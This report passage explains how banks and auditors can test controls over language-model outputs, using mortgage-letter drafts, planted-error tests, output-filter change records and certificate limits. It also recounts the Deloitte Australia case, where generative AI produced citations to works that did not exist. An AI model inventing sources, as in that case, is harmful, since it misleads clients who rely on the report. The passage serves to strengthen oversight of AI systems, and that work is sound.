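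**Vendor access.** A bank that rents a language model usually cannot inspect its training data or internal calculations, and may not learn when the supplier changes it. SR 26-2 acknowledges that suppliers of ordinary models also withhold code, data and methods, but still describes it as sound practice to understand how a bought model works, test it, and monitor whether it remains accurate and suitable. The guidance does not cover language models, but the same reasoning applies. For example, a bank can insert false fees into real answers and count how many its filters catch, without access to the model's internals.

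A firm cannot learn everything a supplier knows about a model by testing it from outside. The AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that build systems on them, which should help. However, its logging duties cover only the logs that a provider or deployer controls. If a bank's supplier holds the only record of which model version answered a customer, the bank may comply with the Act and still be unable to explain the answer. The bank would have to negotiate access to that record and notice of model changes before signing the contract, which a small bank may find difficult with a large supplier.

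## What auditors accept as evidence that a control works

Bank supervisors mostly let firms choose their own controls, but examiners and directors may then ask for evidence that the controls work. Auditors judge this evidence, and they would find almost none that the instruction "users must verify AI output before use" works.

An external auditor works for an independent accounting firm and gives an opinion on a company's financial statements. At larger US public companies, the opinion also covers the controls that keep those statements accurate. An external auditor would normally ignore the example bank's mortgage assistant, because a few wrong fees would barely change the accounts. An internal auditor usually works for the company itself and can examine any of its controls, including those on the assistant. A certifier checks whether an organization's way of managing AI meets a published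 standard.

### How an auditor tests a control

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, issues *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing controls over financial reporting. The standard does not cover chatbots, but an internal auditor can test the assistant's controls in the same way.

The auditor first works out what could go wrong and where, often by following a single transaction from start to finish. At the example bank, the auditor might follow one letter about a mortgage fee from the customer's question to the mailbox and ask at each step how a wrong fee could get in. The auditor then assesses design effectiveness, which means whether the control would work if competent people with the necessary authority carried it out.

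If a control would work as designed, the auditor tests its operating effectiveness, or whether people carried it out. The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they usually produce. Asking staff produces the least and is not enough by itself. Watching them work produces more, and inspecting documents produces more still. Reperformance, in which the auditor carries out the control again and compares the results, produces the most.

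The warning fails at the design stage. "Users" could be anyone, and "verify" does not specify what to check or what to check it against. It also sets no threshold for rejecting an answer and requires no record. Some employees may still check every answer carefully, but the auditor has no records to sample and no earlier result to compare against when reperforming a check.

According to the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), an auditor cannot infer that a control works just because nobody found a mistake.

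*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett, 2026) applies a widely used internal control framework to language models. COSO, a joint body of five accounting and auditing associations, publishes the framework and commissioned the guide. The guide treats a model's outputs as "claims requiring validation". It lists disclaimers under "information and communication", and verification before an output enters official records under "control activities". A disclaimer can therefore remind someone to carry out a control, but a bank still needs the control itself.

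### Why a signature is not enough

The bank could add a box for a manager to sign. The PCAOB's staff alert covers a similar practice, the management review control, in which a manager looks over figures and investigates anything unexpected. A signature on such a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective.

The auditor also needs to know whether the review had the precision to catch an error large enough to matter. A review of revenue by product is generally more precise than a review of total revenue, and investigating small differences makes a review more precise than investigating only large ones.

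In the alert's example, a company has four branches. Each month, every branch's financial controller compares expenses with last year's figures and the forecast, investigates differences above a set amount, and discusses them with the chief financial officer. The auditor considers whether that amount is low enough, repeats the comparison for selected months, and checks whether the controller investigated the right differences. The auditor also tests the computer system that produced the figures.

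At the example bank, a manager who approves 80 letters in ten minutes could miss every wrong fee. A specialist who compares each fee with the customer's contract would catch far more of them. But if the bank's software displays the wrong contract, even a careful specialist will approve the wrong fee, so the auditor has to test that software too.

*Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, applies similar reasoning to auditors' own use of AI. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as the first from any audit regulator. The guidance stresses that reviewers must be able to spot faults in an output, and that they may have to form their own view before comparing it with the tool's output. In one example, a model summarizes a company's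 board minutes, and the auditor still reads the minutes but uses the summary to decide where to concentrate.

The web version of this guidance carries a warning that an AI tool converted it from a PDF and that no person has verified the conversion. The warning usefully directs readers to the official version, but it is not evidence that the conversion is accurate.

### The warning rewritten for client letters

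Suppose the example bank also uses a language model to draft 2,000 letters a month in reply to mortgage questions. It could replace the warning with the rules in this table and set its software to send only letters that have a completed review.

| What the warning leaves open | The bank's rule | What the auditor can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | A trained mortgage specialist who did not request the draft | The list of specialists and the name on each review |
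| What to check | Every amount, date and condition against the customer's contract and payments, and whether a fact that changes the cost is missing | The completed checklist and the contract the specialist opened |
| When to act | The specialist corrects any error that could change what the customer pays, signs or misses | The draft, the final letter and each correction |
| Whether specialists find errors | Another team hides 50 drafts with known errors among each month's letters, and software keeps them from reaching customers | The 50 drafts and the specialists' corrections |
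| What happens if they don't | If specialists miss more than 5 of the 50, the head of mortgages investigates. If they miss more than 10, the bank stops using AI drafts | The monthly results and the resulting decisions |

The bank would also record the correction rate, the share of real drafts that specialists had to correct. Emett suggests a similar measure for AI summaries. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of planted errors specialists catch. Suppose the correction rate falls from 4.5% to 1%. If specialists still catch 90% of the planted errors, the drafts have probably improved, and only about 1.1% now contain an error. If specialists catch only 20%, about 5% of drafts still contain an error, and 80 wrong letters go out each month.

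An auditor might test 25 letters. AS 2201 sets no sample size, but 25 is common for a control that runs many times a day. The auditor should draw the letters from the mail system rather than the review records, which would omit any letter that skipped review. For each letter, the auditor would collect the records in the table and repeat the specialist's check.

Suppose an auditor checks 25 letters and finds 23 in order. One of the other two has a review dated the day after the bank sent it, so someone bypassed the software. The other has a complete record and a signature, but it wrongly tells a customer with an older contract that early repayment is free. Either the specialist did not compare the letter with the contract or the software displayed the wrong contract. Under AS 2201, a control can be effective without working perfectly every time, so the auditor would have to find out how common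 each fault is.

Even 25 clean letters would prove little about rare errors. By the earlier calculation for clean samples, the auditor could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 11% of letters have a fault. Up to about 2,700 of the 24,000 letters sent in a year could therefore be faulty.

The planted errors are a better measure of how well the specialists detect errors. If the specialists catch 540 of the year's 600 planted errors, their detection rate is 90%, give or take about 2.4 percentage points, provided the planted errors resemble real ones.

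### The same test for a guardrail

Ordinary software applies a fixed rule the same way every time, so an auditor can test the rule on a few cases and then check that nobody has changed the program. This method works for the software that blocks unreviewed letters. The PCAOB generally regards automated controls as lower risk, as long as the company controls its computer systems properly.

It works less well for a trained classifier or a judge model, which misses some errors even if nobody changes it. The auditor needs to know how often it misses them, and whether the bank tested the same version that checked the answers sent to customers. The table shows how the bank could document an output filter for statements about mortgage fees.

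| Item | What the bank records | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The filter version that checked each answer | Compares the version in 25 traces with the one approved for that date |
| Threshold | The approved setting and the reason for it | Compares it with the setting in the live system |
| Change approval | The request, the test results and the approval of someone who cannot change the filter | Lists every change made to the live system and checks that approval came first |
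| Test set | Results on 400 planted fee errors and 1,000 correct answers. The filter must catch at least 85% of the errors and block at most 2% of the correct answers | Runs the test again and checks a sample of the labels |
| Exceptions | Every time the filter failed to run or an employee overrode it | Finds out what customers received in those cases |

Emett describes similar rules for an AI system that posts accounting entries automatically when its confidence in a match is above a threshold. More than one person must approve any change to the threshold, and the change must be recorded and followed by a check of sample entries.

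Suppose the auditor finds that an engineer raised the filter's threshold on a Friday, after customers complained about blocked answers, but the approval is dated the following Monday. The auditor runs the test set at the new threshold, and the filter catches 280 of the 400 planted errors instead of 340. The model produces about 33 wrong answers a day, so roughly 15 more than usual would have reached customers over those three days, and the bank can now look for those customers.

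A supplier's update can have the same effect without anyone at the bank changing a setting. The FRC suggests that firms may need to reapprove a tool after an update that materially alters its performance, before using it for something new, when problems appear, or after a certain time. In one of Emett's cases, a legal team uses a model to find termination clauses in contracts. A supplier's update makes the software worse at reading scanned pages, and the team restores the old version within 24 hours of noticing. But the team monitors quarterly, so the fault could have gone unnoticed for up to three months.

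### What certificates and SOC 2 reports leave out

A supplier may offer the bank a certificate instead of test results. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for certifiers, and ISO/IEC (2025) describes their work as a third-party assessment of an organization's AI management system. One requirement, quoted in NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), bars certifiers from also advising their certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk.

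However, AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* says that such standards focus on an organization's practices, whereas the EU AI Act focuses on individual systems. A certified supplier should have a process for handling errors, but the certificate doesn't show how often its model misstates a mortgage fee.

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant describes and assesses a service provider's controls. The report always covers security and may also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also includes tests of how they operated over a period. A Type 2 report can be good evidence that a supplier restricts access to the bank's data. It is not normally evidence that the assistant's answers are correct, because neither the supplier nor the accountant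 has compared them with customers' contracts.

The bank should check which services and dates the report covers, and which controls it assumes customers run themselves. The FRC considers outside assurance valuable but notes that a firm may still test a tool for its own use.

### Deloitte Australia's refund

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind its compliance rules for welfare recipients. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and in August a journalist told the department that an academic had found serious errors in it.

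The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* include that message. The report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that they did not exist. It also gave the wrong title for a real article and, according to the journalist, cited that article for a point it did not make.

Deloitte had used generative AI to complete citations and summarize a court case, and acknowledged that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. It had not followed its own policy on telling the client it used AI. Deloitte refunded the last installment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the original contract value, after the department demanded it. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, also credits a researcher with spotting the errors.

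According to Region, Deloitte itself advises that humans should always review AI output. The released letters do not show who, if anyone, checked the citations before delivery. The control was badly designed if Deloitte assigned nobody to check them, and it did not operate effectively if someone was assigned but skipped the check or did it carelessly. Either way, an auditor could have sampled 25 footnotes and looked up each source, though checking the court summary would have taken longer.

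After the complaint, Deloitte's chief risk officer directed what the firm called an independent review. Deloitte corrected the citations and the summary and told the department that the report's findings and recommendations were unaffected. They may be right despite the citation errors, but Deloitte had an interest in the review's result. Under AS 2201, an auditor who wants to use other people's work must consider how objective they are.

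### Safety or paperwork

One objection is that collecting this evidence produces records without making anyone safer. CFO reports that companies have complained about how much detail auditors and PCAOB inspectors want for management reviews. Deloitte already had a policy on AI, and another form might not have made anyone look up the sources.

Auditors' own record gives the objection some support. The PCAOB's inspectors examined 309 audits in 2010 and found that in 46 of them, or 15%, the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's controls. In a tenth of the audits it reviewed, the UK regulator found weaknesses that the firms' own quality reviewers had missed, according to Accountancy Age's *FRC highlights flaws in audit engagement review processes* (2016). These figures are old and count faults in audits rather than any resulting harm, but they show that professional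 reviewers can complete a process and still miss what it was supposed to catch.

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) looked at how audit firms approve automated tools. Scottish Financial News' *FRC* reports that the six largest UK firms had "no formal monitoring" to quantify how these tools affected audit quality. The firms mainly tracked how much people used the tools.

Emett replies that the aim is "traceability, not paperwork", and that firms should keep records in proportion to the risk. This reply is persuasive for records that measure results. The 50 planted drafts add only 2.5% to the specialists' work and show whether the specialists find errors. The filter's change record let the auditor estimate how many extra wrong answers had reached customers. A signature alone provides neither kind of information, so the objection holds for signatures.

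Even good measures can become misleading once people have to meet them. Specialists may learn to recognize planted errors, or make trivial corrections to look busy. The bank can reduce this by varying the planted errors, counting only material corrections, and having someone else check some of those corrections. It should also stop keeping any record that nobody has used to find a fault or make a decision.

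### Evidence that audited controls reduce harm

The bank could test the effect on customers directly by randomly splitting the teams that send mortgage letters into three groups. The first would see only the warning, the second would follow the new rules, and the third would follow the same rules and face unannounced audits. Reviewers would have the customers' contracts and count the material errors left in the letters, without knowing which group had sent each one. The bank would also track refunds, delays and hours worked.

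Suppose 5% of drafts contain a material error, and that people who see only the warning catch half of them while people who follow the rules catch 90%. The share of letters with a material error would be 2.5% in the first group and 0.5% in the second, and about 600 letters in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

The effect of the audits would be harder to measure. If the rules alone left 1% of letters wrong and the audits reduced this to 0.5%, the bank would need about 4,700 letters in each group to detect the difference. Collecting them would take seven months at 2,000 letters a month across the three groups, or longer if letters from the same team tended to contain the same errors. The reviewers would need about 1,400 hours at six minutes a letter.

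If the rules reduced errors but the audits did not reduce them further, the bank could audit less often and give the specialists more time. If neither helped, the bank would do better to let software calculate the fees.
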